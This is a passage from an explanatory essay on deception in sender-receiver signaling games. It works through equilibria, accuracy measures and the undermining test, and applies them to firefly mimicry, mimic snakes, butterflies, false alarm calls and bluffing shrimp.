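Signal A changes the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). The receiver can then expect 8 from the compromise between states 1 and 2, and no more than 5 from any other act. The same is true of signals B and C, with their own pairs of states. The sender always gets 10, the highest payoff in the game, so neither player gains by changing strategy.

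Every signal in this code meets Skyrms's definition every time the sender uses it, because it raises the probability of a false state from 1/3 to 1/2, gives the sender a payoff of 10 instead of 2, and gives the receiver 8 instead of 10. Contrary to what Kant would have expected, the receiver has no reason to stop listening, because the best act without a signal would bring only 5.3 on average.

In *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, Fallis objects that such signals merely leave the receiver less well informed than he could have been. In the symmetrical game, each signal raises the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2, which is an improvement on every accuracy measure discussed earlier. Fallis concludes that Kant would not have called this deception. But he notes that Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan used the word more broadly in 1977, holding that one can deceive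 people by preventing them from becoming better informed. Fallis accepts that Skyrms has shown universal deception to be possible in that sense.

If deception requires a loss of accuracy, however, no equilibrium can be universally deceptive. Averaged over the states in which the sender uses a signal M, the change in the log error is

−Σ P(S|M) log2 [P(S|M)/P(S)].

This is the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it is never positive. If M misleads the receiver in some states, it must therefore make the receiver's probabilities more accurate in at least one other state where the sender uses it. The Brier and spherical rules give the same result, because under both the expected error is lowest for someone who holds the correct probabilities.

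Kant's conclusion therefore holds under the accuracy test, but for a different reason. Kant thought people would stop believing liars, whereas this argument depends only on Bayes' rule and applies to any code, whether or not it is an equilibrium. The argument assumes that the receiver's probabilities match the signal's current use. If the sentinel in the earlier bird example suddenly swapped its two signals, birds that still relied on the old frequencies could be wrong every time until they learned or evolved a new response.

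### Misleading signals in the mixed code

A code can still be an equilibrium if only some uses of its signals are misleading. In the mixed code for the mating game, terrestrial females usually send signal 1 and amphibious females signal 2, but each type sends the other's signal two times out of nine. As shown earlier, this is an equilibrium, because the male's best response to either signal is the beach, where these females get the highest payoff in the game.

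A female misleads the male when she sends the other type's usual signal, which happens in 2/3 × 2/9 of all encounters, or about 15 percent. In the related equilibria where both types send their usual signal equally often, the share of misleading encounters is between 13 and 22 percent under the log rule.

This example has a weakness as evidence that deception can last, because the misleading signals don't change what the male does. But in a game with costly signals, misleading signals can persist at equilibrium and also change the receiver's behavior.

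### Bluffing with a costly signal

Shea and colleagues present such a game, adapted from one by Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger (2013). This time the males are the senders. One male in four is high-quality, and the rest are low-quality. All males want to mate, but females want to mate only with high-quality males. A female who refuses gets a payoff of 1, because she can still mate elsewhere.

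A male can send either a free signal or a costly one, such as a demanding display. The costly signal reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. The table lists the male's payoff first, after this reduction.

| Male and signal | Female mates | Female refuses |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, costly signal | 1.75, 2 | 0.75, 1 |
| High quality, free signal | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
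| Low quality, costly signal | 1.5, 0 | 0.5, 1 |
| Low quality, free signal | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A fully honest code is not an equilibrium with these costs. If only high-quality males sent the costly signal, females would always accept it. A low-quality male could then get 1.5 by bluffing, instead of the 1 he gets by sending the free signal. Honesty would be an equilibrium only if the signal cost him at least 1. The biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle uses this idea to explain honest signals between animals with conflicting interests: the cost of sending the signals keeps them honest. According to *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, complete honesty in a well-known model of begging offspring is likewise stable only if the cost is relatively high.

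With a lower signal cost, there is what biologists call a hybrid equilibrium. Low-quality males bluff some of the time, with probability b, and females accept the costly signal some of the time, with probability a.

A female will sometimes accept and sometimes refuse only if both are worth the same to her. Accepting is worth 2 × P(high | costly signal), and refusing is worth 1, so the posterior must be 1/2:

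P(high | costly signal) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 3b/4) = 1/2.

This gives b = 1/3. Similarly, a low-quality male uses both signals only if they earn him the same payoff. A bluff earns him 1 + a − 1/2 on average, and the free signal earns him 1, so a = 1/2. High-quality males then get 1.25 on average from the costly signal, more than the 1 they would get from the free one, so they always send the costly signal. Females always refuse a male who sends the free signal, because only low-quality males send it.

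When a low-quality male bluffs, the probability that he is low-quality falls from 3/4 to 1/2. With only two states, this is misleading on every accuracy measure. If the female accepts, he gets 1.5 instead of 1 and she gets 0 instead of 1, so the bluff also meets Skyrms's definition. Shea and colleagues call it bona fide deception, although they also require the signal to have false content. Fallis and Lewis agree that it is deception because the signal is misleading and part of an equilibrium.

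Deception is common in this code. Bluffs make up half of all costly signals, and one encounter in eight ends with a female accepting a low-quality male. On average, a female gets exactly 1, the same as if she ignored the signals and refused everyone, so the bluffs cancel out everything she could have gained from the information. Low-quality males also get 1 on average, so only the high-quality males are better off than they would be without signals.

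Raising the cost of bluffing doesn't make bluffs less frequent until the cost is high enough for complete honesty. If the signal cost low-quality males 3/4 instead of 1/2, they would still bluff one time in three, but females would accept the signal three-quarters of the time, so more deceptions would succeed. The rate of bluffing has to keep females indifferent, so it depends on their payoffs and on how common high-quality males are.

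### Whether evolution keeps the bluffs

A code can be an equilibrium without being stable, because a small disturbance may lead the population away from it. As explained earlier, selection does not restore the mating game's mixed code after such a disturbance.

In the costly-signal game, changes in one population affect selection on the other. Suppose high-quality males keep sending the costly signal and females keep refusing males who send the free one. Let b and a now be the shares of low-quality males that bluff and of females that accept the costly signal. The replicator dynamics give

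db/dt = b(1 − b)(a − 1/2)
da/dt = a(1 − a)(1/4 − 3b/4).

If more than a third of low-quality males bluff, acceptance becomes less common. Once fewer than half of females accept, bluffing declines. When the share of bluffers falls below a third, acceptance recovers, which later makes bluffing profitable again. The two shares cycle around the equilibrium, and a small disturbance leads to a small cycle that neither grows nor dies out.

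The averages over a cycle still equal the equilibrium values. The first equation implies that the logarithm of b/(1 − b) changes at the rate a − 1/2. Over a complete cycle b returns to its starting value, so a must average 1/2. By the same reasoning, b averages 1/3. A biologist who sampled such a population only once might find much more or much less bluffing than this average.

The result depends on how strategies spread. In the best-response dynamics, where a small share of each population at a time switches to the current best strategy, the cycles shrink and the population approaches the equilibrium. But if a large disturbance leaves fewer than a quarter of females accepting the costly signal, even high-quality males do better with the free one. The game also has an equilibrium in which no male sends the costly signal and females refuse all males.

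Real populations are finite, so chance also affects which strategies spread. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, simulated individual animals to test whether hybrid equilibria survive this randomness. They found that these equilibria can evolve and are stable over a range of signal costs. They suggest that the dynamics might also help biologists detect hybrid equilibria in nature.

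There is also some evidence from people. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory experiment in which Rubin and colleagues had participants play a signaling game with a conflict of interest, and partially informative communication developed. The comparison group played a game with aligned interests, so the experiment did not establish whether the cost of the signal kept communication partly honest.

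### A finite population in which one side wins

Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, reach a very different result for a game in which the sender and receiver have opposite interests. The sender sees a coin toss and either reports the result truthfully or lies. The receiver either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins by guessing the toss correctly, and otherwise the sender wins.

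Lying spreads among senders when more than half of receivers believe them, and believing declines among receivers when more than half of senders lie. In an infinitely large population, the replicator dynamics again produce endless cycles, this time around the point where half of senders lie and half of receivers believe.

Vieira and Fontanari then simulated finite populations, with the same number of players in each role. At each step, a randomly chosen player in each role compares payoffs with another player in that role. If the other player did better, the first copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. A large population follows the predicted cycle for a while, but random fluctuations eventually eliminate one strategy in each role. The average time until this happens grows only in proportion to population size, whereas the time a population takes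 to leave a stable mixture of strategies usually grows exponentially with its size.

Which side wins depends on the ratio

γ = (receiver's payoff for winning − payoff for losing) / (sender's payoff for winning − payoff for losing).

When γ is below 1, senders have more at stake than receivers, and the probability that the receivers win approaches 1 as the population grows. When γ is above 1, the senders win instead. The side with more at stake copies successful strategies faster, so it is likely to settle on a single strategy first. The other side can then adapt to that strategy and win. In one run with 1,000 players in each role and γ = 0.5, the liars died out, and then believers took over among the receivers.

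In smaller populations, a strategy may benefit from being rare at first. If only a tenth of receivers start as believers and senders adapt much faster than receivers, senders do better by telling the truth because most receivers are disbelievers. Truth-tellers then take over, which lets believers take over too. This effect disappears as the population grows.

These outcomes are permanent only because players copy existing strategies and never try new ones. If all senders lied and all receivers believed them, a single receiver who disbelieved the reports would win every time. This is therefore not an equilibrium, and one mutation could end it. Vieira and Fontanari suggest that their result favors subtle, low-risk manipulation on social media over high-stakes deception. That claim goes well beyond the model, which has no new strategies and represents risk only through the payoffs.

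It is also doubtful whether the winning senders deceive anyone in the information-theoretic sense. When all senders lie, a report of "heads" carries a full bit of information, because it raises the probability of the true state, tails, to 1. The receivers lose because they respond badly to the signal, as in the codes of Lewis's game that always lead to the wrong act. At the center of the cycle, where half the senders lie, the reports carry no information, so they don't mislead anyone.

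In between, the accuracy test can give surprising results. Suppose 70 percent of senders lie and the receiver knows this. A report of "heads" then lowers the receiver's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.3. If the coin landed heads, the sender told the truth but misled the receiver. If it landed tails, the report was a lie, yet it made the receiver more accurate by raising the probability of tails to 0.7.

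### Deception as a use that undermines the signal

In the costly-signal game, low-quality males can deceive females only because they don't bluff too often. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2011), in a review of *Signals*, proposed defining deception by this feature. Some uses of a signal help keep a code in place, while others, "if more common, would undermine it". Godfrey-Smith calls these maintaining and non-maintaining uses, and counts only the non-maintaining ones as deceptive. This definition doesn't require choosing an accuracy measure or a payoff baseline. It also preserves part of Kant's idea, because deception that becomes too common destroys the trust it depends on.

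Fallis and Lewis turn the proposal into a test. Suppose the sender uses signal M in state S, and the receiver responds to M with A. The use of M in S is non-maintaining if some increase in how often the sender uses M in S would make another response to M better for the receiver than A.

The test gives a plausible result for the costly signal. If low-quality males bluffed even slightly more than a third of the time, females would do better to refuse every male who sent the signal, so bluffing is non-maintaining. High-quality males already send the signal every time, so they cannot send it more often. In the pooling code of the mating game, amphibious females also send signal 1 every time, so by this test, as by the accuracy measures, they don't deceive the male.

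Fallis and Lewis use the mixed code to argue that the test fails in both directions. Signal 1 misleads the male when an amphibious female sends it. But if amphibious females sent it every time, the probabilities after the signal would be (7/16, 9/16, 0). He would still get 8 at the beach and only 5.6 in the water, so his response would stay the same. The misleading signal therefore counts as maintaining under the test.

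Signal 2, by contrast, is informative when an amphibious female sends it, since it raises the probability of her true type from 1/3 to 7/9. Let z be the probability that amphibious females send it. After signal 2, the male can expect

10z / (z + 2/9)

from the water and 8 from the beach. The water becomes better once z exceeds 8/9, so the test counts an honest use of the signal as deceptive. One could try to repair the test by requiring that the receiver go back to what he would have done without a signal. But without a signal the male would also choose the water, so this doesn't help.

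A defender of Godfrey-Smith could object that the test should cover only small increases. In the mixed code, z is 7/9, and it has to rise by a ninth before the male changes his response. However, a similar equilibrium avoids this objection. If each type sends its usual signal four-fifths of the time, the male expects exactly 8 from both the water and the beach after signal 2. Any increase in the honest use of signal 2 then makes the water better.

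Another possible defense is that Godfrey-Smith is concerned with the stability of the whole code, while Fallis and Lewis look only at the response to the signal in question. On that reading, the misleading use of signal 1 is non-maintaining after all. If amphibious females sent it more than about 94 percent of the time, nearly all females who sent signal 2 would be terrestrial, and the male would change his response to signal 2 and take them to dry land. But honest use of signal 2 would still count as deceptive. It would disrupt the code sooner, because once z exceeds about 81 percent, the male does better to respond to signal 1 by choosing dry land.

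This is because the male changes his behavior whenever a signal becomes informative enough, not only when he stops trusting it. He goes to the beach because he is uncertain about the female's type, so amphibious females who reveal their type too clearly lose this advantage, even though they mislead no one. The undermining test therefore works best when receivers respond to a signal because they take it as good evidence for one state, as females do with the males' display.

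Game 3 is a better counterexample to the claim that all deception is non-maintaining. An amphibious female's signal 1 misleads the male and sends him to dry land, where he gets nothing, instead of to the beach. Even if every amphibious female sent signal 1, he would have no better response than dry land. But that code is not an equilibrium, so it does not show that harmful deception can last without the risk of undermining itself.

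### How frequent deception can be

In *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, Martínez (2015) argues that deceptive signals need not undermine themselves. The paper presents games in which they can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information between sender and receiver.

Communication can persist even when deception is very frequent, as a change to the costly-signal game shows. Suppose a high-quality mate is worth 100 to a female instead of 2, but only one male in 200 is high-quality. A female is now indifferent when a male who sends the costly signal has a 1 percent chance of being high-quality. Low-quality males keep her indifferent by bluffing about half the time. Ninety-nine out of a hundred costly signals are bluffs, yet the signal still doubles the probability that a male is high-quality, from 0.5 to 1 percent.

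Each bluff misleads the female only slightly, however, lowering the probability that the male is of low quality from 99.5 to 99 percent. As the earlier argument about universal deception showed, the more often a signal misleads, the less it can mislead each time, on average, because its rare honest uses must at least make up for the lost accuracy. These bluffs also remain non-maintaining, because females would do better to refuse if bluffs became slightly more frequent. A use of a signal can therefore be very common and still be at the limit of what receivers will tolerate.

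Fallis and Lewis dispute Martínez's interpretation of Godfrey-Smith's proposal. For Martínez, the use of a signal in a state is non-maintaining if and only if always using that signal in that state would lead the receiver to respond to all signals in the same way (a pooling strategy). Fallis and Lewis test this criterion on one of Martínez's examples, where the sender always sends signal 1 in every state except state 2. If the sender always sent it in state 2 as well, the receiver would never get any other signal and would always perform the same act. But he would still respond differently if another signal arrived, so his strategy would not have become a pooling one. By Martínez's criterion, sending signal 1 in state 2 should therefore count as maintaining, although Martínez says it is not.

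Fallis and Lewis also reject Martínez's example of deception without any non-maintaining use, in which the sender sends signal 3 in state 1. If the sender always did so, the receiver would change his response to signal 3, though he would not respond to every signal in the same way. Under their test, that change is enough to make the use non-maintaining.

The disagreement is partly about whether deception is supposed to undermine the response to one signal or the transfer of information as a whole. A receiver may stop responding to one signal as before and still learn from the others. Martínez's claim that deception need not destroy the transfer of information can therefore be true even if Fallis and Lewis are right that more of the same deception would change the response to signal 3. Martínez's question is more useful for biologists who want to know whether animals will keep communicating.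 The response to the particular signal matters more for explaining why deceivers do not use it all the time.

Other models suggest that communication can survive considerable conflict of interest. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, varied how far the players' interests coincide and let their strategies evolve. The degree of common interest strongly predicted how much information the signals carried. But in rare games, signals carried substantial information even though the players had almost no common interest and sending a signal did not reduce the sender's payoff.

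Rowell, Ellner and Reeve (2006), in *Why animals lie*, add that animals often signal to more than one listener. In their model, several kinds of listener overhear the same signal and have different payoffs from responding to it. Signalers can then deceive fairly often without making listeners stop believing the signal altogether.

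## Fireflies, harmless mimics and bluffs as test cases

Almost everyone agrees that a predator imitating a mate deceives its prey, so a definition of deception that denies this needs a good reason. Signals from fireflies, snakes, butterflies, birds and monkeys provide such test cases, and field studies show how often these signals work and how receivers adapt.

### Fireflies that answer the wrong species

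In many firefly species, males flash as they fly and females answer from a perch. Females of some species in the genus *Photuris* also answer males of other species, often in the genus *Photinus*, and eat those they catch. James Lloyd described this hunting in papers from 1965 and 1975. Some females can imitate several prey species and match their answer to the male's species.

The lure often fails. Lloyd found that one *Photuris* species captured 4, 9, 20 and 54 percent of the males of four prey species. In *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024) observed females hunting in a Mexican forest. Females that exchanged more signals with males drew more of them within striking distance, but only 9 of 92 observations ended in a capture. Males fly directly to females of their own species, but they often hovered for several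 minutes near a *Photuris* female, and many dropped out of reach when she approached.

These males may therefore be able to tell the two apart. It is also uncertain how closely this predator copies its prey. The earlier study *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi* (2022) did not compare the two species' flashes, so it cautions that attracting males does not by itself show mimicry.

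The simplest model ignores such differences. It has three states, in which a mate, a predator or nothing of interest is nearby. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* gives these states probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The signals are the mating flash and darkness, and the male's acts are to approach or stay away.

At first only mates flash, so a male who sees a flash can be certain it came from a mate. Then a mutant predator flashes too. The male still responds as before, so when the predator flashes, the probability he assigns to a predator falls from 1/6 to zero, which misleads him as badly as any signal could.

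Suppose that the mutation spreads until every predator flashes, and that males adapt. Half of all places now produce a flash, so by Bayes' rule

P(mate | flash) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3
P(predator | flash) = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

The next table gives the errors when a predator is present.

| | Mate | Predator | Nothing | Log error | Brier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal yet | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2.58 | 1.06 |
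| Flash, before males adapt | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 2 |
| Flash, after males adapt | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.89 |

After adaptation, the predator's flash makes the male's probabilities more accurate under both rules, so it does not mislead him. Approaching may still be his best choice. If he gains 1 from mating and loses no more than 2 on average from approaching a predator, the two-in-three chance of a mate makes up for the risk. If a predator has a one-in-ten chance of catching him, he should stay away only if being eaten is a greater loss than 20 matings.

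### When the flash stops misleading

As more predators flash, the flash stops misleading males before all predators use it. Suppose a share k of predators flash and males always know the current value of k. After a flash, the probability of a predator is k/(2 + k), which is below the prior of 1/6 as long as k is less than 0.4. Under the log rule, the flash therefore misleads even these fully adapted males until 40 percent of predators use it. Under the Brier rule, it misleads them until about 75 percent do. A convincing imitation that only a few predators can manage would thus keep misleading males indefinitely.

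The result also depends on how common the three states are. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for a mate, 0.1 for a predator and 0.3 for nothing. If all predators flash, the adapted male's probabilities after a flash are (6/7, 1/7, 0). The log error falls from 3.32 to 2.81, but the Brier error rises from 1.26 to 1.47, so the predator's flash now counts as misleading under the Brier rule.

However, it does so for a poor reason. With two mates for every predator, as in the first example, the Brier error rises whenever fewer than two-sevenths of places are empty, but the number of empty places has nothing to do with how the predator treats the male. The flash only rules out "nothing" and leaves the ratio of mates to predators unchanged, so this is the same behavior that led Fallis and Lewis to criticize the Brier rule.

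### Accepting or rejecting the result

Fallis and Lewis accept this result. They consider two ways to avoid it. One is to loosen the notion of misleading, but then turning over an empty cup would also count as misleading the passer-by. The other is to drop the requirement that a deceptive signal mislead, but they think this would confuse deceiving people with keeping them in the dark. They call the predator sneaky rather than deceptive.

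Skyrms and Barrett find this kind of answer unacceptable. If the flash means "receptive female or hungry predator", it can never be false. By the same reasoning, a street vendor who calls a fake watch a genuine Rolex would be saying nothing false, provided that vendors often do this. Biologists would also lose the distinction between true and false signals, which they need.

A reader of *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* objects that the accuracy test looks at the wrong probability. The male approaches because the flash raises the probability of a mate, which is a change in the wrong direction. The reader adds that any other signal would have given him more information about the predator. This is true of a flash that only predators used, but not of darkness, which rules out a predator once all predators flash.

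In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis later gave an account of the content of signals under which mimicry does mislead and deceive. They still required deception to mislead, but no longer accepted that the adapted male avoids being deceived.

### Harmless snakes and the choice of states

Another reader of the essay suggests a simpler example, a harmless snake colored like a venomous one. Several harmless species have colored rings like those of coral snakes, and harmless droneflies resemble honeybees. In the snake example, the state is whether the snake is venomous, the signal is its pattern, and the receiver is a predator that either attacks or keeps away.

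*Problems for Predictive Information* (2020) gives an invented example in which 25 percent of all snakes are venomous, but 80 percent of brightly banded ones are. When a predator sees a harmless banded snake, the probability it assigns to the true state, "harmless", falls from 0.75 to 0.20. With only two states, the banding is misleading on every accuracy measure, even though the predator knows the correct frequencies.

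The snake and the firefly seem to differ only because of how the modeler has divided the states. Suppose that all the venomous snakes are banded coral snakes and all the harmless banded ones are kingsnakes. Coral snakes then make up 25 percent of the total, kingsnakes 6.25 percent and other snakes the rest. If the modeler treats each of the three as a separate state, the bands raise the probability of a kingsnake from 0.0625 to 0.20. The Brier error falls from 1.41 to 1.28 and the log error also falls, so the same kingsnake no longer misleads the same predator.

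This happens under the log rule for any mimic with a state of its own. As shown earlier, a signal that the sender always uses in a state cannot lower the probability of that state. So if each kind of sender is given its own state, a consistent mimic never misleads an adapted receiver.

One remedy is to combine states in which the same act is best for the receiver. A male firefly should stay away from both a predator and an empty place, so the states become "mate" and "no mate". The predator's flash lowers the probability of the true state, "no mate", from 2/3 to 1/3, which is misleading on every measure. This fits the reader's objection that the male approaches because the flash falsely suggests a mate. In the snake example, the states become "attack" and "keep away", and the kingsnake's signal is also misleading.

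The remedy creates a problem for anyone who shares Fallis and Lewis's view of the mating game. In that game, the water is the male's best choice whether the female is amphibious or purely aquatic. Combining these two states gives a prior probability of 2/3 that the water is best, which signal 1 of the pooling code lowers to 1/2. An amphibious female who sends signal 1 would then count as misleading the male, although Fallis and Lewis hold that she only withholds information.

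### Two butterflies that both taste bad

Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike, and both taste unpleasant. A bird that eats one learns to avoid both, so each species benefits from the resemblance. Biologists call this Müllerian mimicry, whereas the harmless snake is an example of Batesian mimicry. Artiga and Paternotte think the butterflies hide part of the truth but do not deceive, because their resemblance does not serve to give the bird a false representation.

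The accuracy test gives the same result for the viceroy as for the adapted firefly. Suppose the states are monarch, viceroy and edible butterfly, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If both unpleasant species share a pattern that no edible one has, seeing a viceroy changes the bird's probabilities to (6/7, 1/7, 0). These numbers match the second firefly example, so the Brier error again rises from 1.26 to 1.47 and the log error falls.

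A bird should avoid a viceroy even if it knows the butterfly isn't a monarch, but a firefly should not treat a predator like a mate. The benefit condition in Skyrms's definition separates the two cases. The viceroy's pattern carries misinformation because it raises the probability that the butterfly is a monarch. But a bird that knew the truth would also leave the viceroy alone, so the viceroy gains nothing relative to the full-information baseline. Grouping states by the receiver's best act gives the same result, since the pattern raises the probability of "unpleasant" from 0.7 to 1.

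The two kinds of mimicry also have different effects as they become more common. Additional harmless snakes with bands weaken the bands as a warning, which eventually favors predators that attack, whereas additional unpleasant butterflies with the shared pattern strengthen its warning. Godfrey-Smith proposes that a deceptive use of a signal would undermine the signal if it became more frequent, and this handles the contrast well.

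However, the exact test that Fallis and Lewis derive from the proposal has trouble with consistent mimics. If every predatory firefly already flashes, predators cannot use the signal more often, so the test counts the flash as a maintaining use. Males could still come to ignore the flash if predators became more common, but the test considers only how often the sender uses the signal in a given state, and that would not change.

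### Mimics without models

A mimic may outlast the species it resembles. Coral snakes disappeared from the Sandhills of North Carolina around 1960. *Problems for Predictive Information* describes a study by Akcali and Pfennig (2014) of scarlet kingsnakes collected there over the following decades. The kingsnakes kept their bands and came to resemble the absent coral snakes more precisely. Kingsnakes in other regions did not become more precise mimics in the same period, and similar snakes in the Sandhills that do not mimic coral snakes did not change.

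Some snakes in the area are venomous, but no banded ones are, so the bands now raise the probability of "harmless" to 1. They carry no misinformation and mislead nobody, according to both Skyrms's condition and the accuracy test. But predators that avoid banded snakes still lose a meal, for the same reason as before.

This problem differs from that of the adapted firefly because these predators have not adapted to the present snake frequencies. Fallis and Lewis assume that receivers respond optimally to the senders' current strategy, which in the Sandhills would mean attacking banded snakes. The bands would still count as misleading if the analysis used the frequencies to which the predators did adapt.

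*Problems for Predictive Information* warns that a change of this kind loses part of the appeal of Skyrms's account, which is that information consists in objective correlations. If information depends on the receiver's outdated or mistaken probabilities, the receiver can invent it. For example, a sailor who associates storms with Poseidon's anger would receive information about Poseidon from a storm. Using past frequencies avoids this example, since storms never correlated with the god's moods, but a biologist must then decide which past period counts.

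Artiga and Paternotte have less trouble with the Sandhills case because their definition depends on the function of the resemblance. A mimic does not need a living model nearby, or even a particular model species. The caterpillar of the moth *Hemeroplanes triptolemus* looks like a snake, but not like any known species. A formal model can represent this case if it treats "snake" as a single state, but not if it pairs each mimic with a particular species.

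### False alarms over food

False alarm calls exploit a response that protects receivers when the alarm is true. The pied babbler, which gives misleading calls to its own young, is itself deceived by the fork-tailed drongo's false alarms. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes how babblers protect themselves better by responding to drongos' alarms, but lose food when the alarms are false. In a signaling game, the basic states are "predator" and "no predator", the signals are a call and silence, and the acts are to flee and to keep feeding.

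*Monkeys crying wolf?* (Wheeler, 2009) gives more detailed measurements for the capuchin monkeys introduced earlier. Wheeler counted a call as deceptive only if it was the urgent kind that monkeys give to dangerous animals, there was no sign of a threat, no other monkey had called in the previous minute and the caller was not under attack. Wheeler recorded such calls in 25 of 499 observation periods, each spent watching a single monkey, and subordinates gave 24 of them. Most callers used them more when the bananas were on a few platforms, where dominant monkeys could keep others away.

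The 40 percent rate of flight given earlier is the share of calls after which at least one nearby monkey fled, according to The Scientist, not the rate for each listener. Wheeler (2010), in *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts*, followed one listener at a time. Near contested food, the listener fled after 7.6 percent of 105 calls, only looked around after 21.9 percent and ignored the rest. Away from such food, listeners fled after 27.3 percent of 44 calls.

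The monkeys do not seem to recognize false alarms by their sound. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, found at most slight acoustic differences between false and real alarms. They then played recordings to monkeys that were not competing for food, and these monkeys reacted to 11 of 12 false alarms and 10 of 12 real ones. The setting therefore explains the weaker response better than the sound does, although monkeys competing for food may ignore all signals more often.

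An analysis of such calls should thus treat the setting as part of what the receiver knows. In an invented example, a predator is near 1 percent of the time, and monkeys then call 90 percent of the time. When no predator is near, they call 5 percent of the time around contested food and 0.5 percent of the time elsewhere. A call then raises the probability of a predator to about 15 percent around the food and 65 percent elsewhere, so a listener might stay near the food but flee elsewhere.

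Near the food, a false alarm still misleads the adapted listener, because it lowers the probability of "no predator" from 0.99 to 0.85. Adaptation weakens the deception without removing it. As with the snakes, this result depends on the choice of states. If "no predator, but the caller wants the food" were a separate state in which monkeys always called, the false alarm would raise that state's probability.

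Other species adapt differently. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played warning calls to Siberian jays, whose neighbors sometimes give false warnings to get at their food. Breeding birds fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbor or a stranger. By contrast, in *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found that these monkeys responded to alarms more often when competition for food was high. The study found deceptive calls but no direct evidence that receivers defend against them. Whether receivers have adapted must therefore be tested in each species.

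### Threats that an animal cannot carry out

Mantis shrimps are a well-known example of bluffing. They threaten rivals by spreading the limbs they strike with. A shrimp that has just molted has a soft shell and is in no condition to fight, but it may still give the display. In the signaling game, the states are "hard shell" and "soft shell", the signals are the display and no display, and a rival can attack or retreat.

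Suppose that 10 percent of the animals are soft, and that 80 percent of hard animals and half of soft ones give the display. The display lowers the probability of a soft shell from 10 to about 6.5 percent, so a soft animal that gives it misleads its rival. If the rival retreats but would have attacked had it known the truth, the bluff also meets Skyrms's definition.

But if soft animals always gave the display, seeing the display would raise the probability of a soft shell to about 12 percent. The bluff would then no longer carry misinformation or make the rival's probabilities less accurate, even if the rival still retreated. The partial bluffing in the costly-signal game avoids this problem because weak males use the signal less often than strong ones.

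Whether more bluffing would undermine the display depends on how harmful a fight would be. A rival might still do better to retreat when the chance of a soft opponent is 12 percent. The table compares the cases, using two states for the snakes, alarms and threats, and three for the fireflies and butterflies.

| Case | Deceptive by Skyrms's test? | Misleading by the accuracy test? | Would more frequent use undermine the signal? |
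|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly, before males adapt | Yes, once it recurs | Yes | If approaching predators costs males enough |
| Firefly, after all predators flash and males adapt | Yes | Log rule: no; Brier rule: sometimes | No, use is already at its maximum |
| Harmless snake, model present | Yes | Yes | If predators would then attack |
| Harmless snake, model gone | No | No, by current frequencies | Attacking is already the better response |
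| Viceroy among monarchs | No | Log rule: no; Brier rule: sometimes | No |
| False alarm over food | Yes, if the listener flees | Yes | Yes |
| Threat by a soft-shelled animal | If soft animals display less often than hard ones and the rival retreats | If soft animals display less often than hard ones | Depends on the cost of a fight |

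## Definitions that let a signal say something false

Once male fireflies have adapted to a predator's flash, Skyrms's definition counts both that flash and signal 1 of the pooling code as deceptive, while the log rule counts neither as misleading. Yet many people would call the predator deceptive but not the amphibious female, who merely hides her type.

The two cases could differ in what their signals mean. If the flash means "mate here", it is false when a predator sends it, even though the male assigns the right probabilities. If signal 1 means "terrestrial or amphibious", it is true whichever of the two sends it, so the female only withholds information. This distinction requires a rule that gives the flash the content "mate" rather than "mate or predator".

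One rule would let a signal exclude every state it makes very unlikely, say below 1 percent, and not only those it makes impossible. Birch rejects this, following the philosopher Fred Dretske, partly because such contents do not combine properly. Suppose a signal leaves 200 states equally likely. Each has a probability of 0.5 percent, so the signal would exclude all of them, although one must be the actual state. The rule also would not exclude a predator in the firefly case, because the probability of a predator after a flash is one in three.

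Another option is to define a signal's content as the information it has the function of carrying, so that a false signal is a malfunction. Birch objects that an animal may send a false signal while functioning perfectly, because lying can serve its interests. Selection also favors signals that shift the probabilities enough to produce a useful response, and rarely requires them to rule out a state.

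### The nearest separating equilibrium

Birch instead develops Dennis Stampe's 1977 proposal that the content of a representation depends on what it would indicate under ideal conditions. For Birch, the ideal condition is a separating equilibrium, where each state has its own signal. A signal's content is the set of states it would leave possible at the separating equilibrium nearest to the actual population. The signal is false if the sender uses it in a state outside that set. Birch's earlier proof that content cannot be false does not apply to this definition, because the content now comes from a hypothetical population and the false uses from the actual one.

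"Nearest" has three senses. If the population is already at a separating equilibrium, that equilibrium is the nearest. If it isn't, but the game has separating equilibria, the nearest is the one closest to the population's current mix of strategies. If the game has none, the nearest is the one that would be created by the smallest change in the game's parameters, such as the cost of a signal.

The rule requires equilibrium in its usual sense, which is stricter than Birch's description of an equilibrium as a stationary point of the replicator dynamics. Under that description, any population in which all senders share one strategy and all receivers share one strategy would be an equilibrium, because the replicator dynamics never introduce new strategies.

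Birch's example is the Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in 1991. An animal is either needy or healthy and can signal to a relative at a cost c. The relative can give it water at a cost d. The water is worth a to a needy animal and b to a healthy one, with a greater than b, and r is their degree of relatedness. Signaling only when needy is in the sender's interest if

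a ≥ c + rd ≥ b.

If b is greater than c + rd, healthy animals also gain from getting water by signaling. A hybrid equilibrium can then exist, in which needy animals always signal and healthy ones sometimes do.

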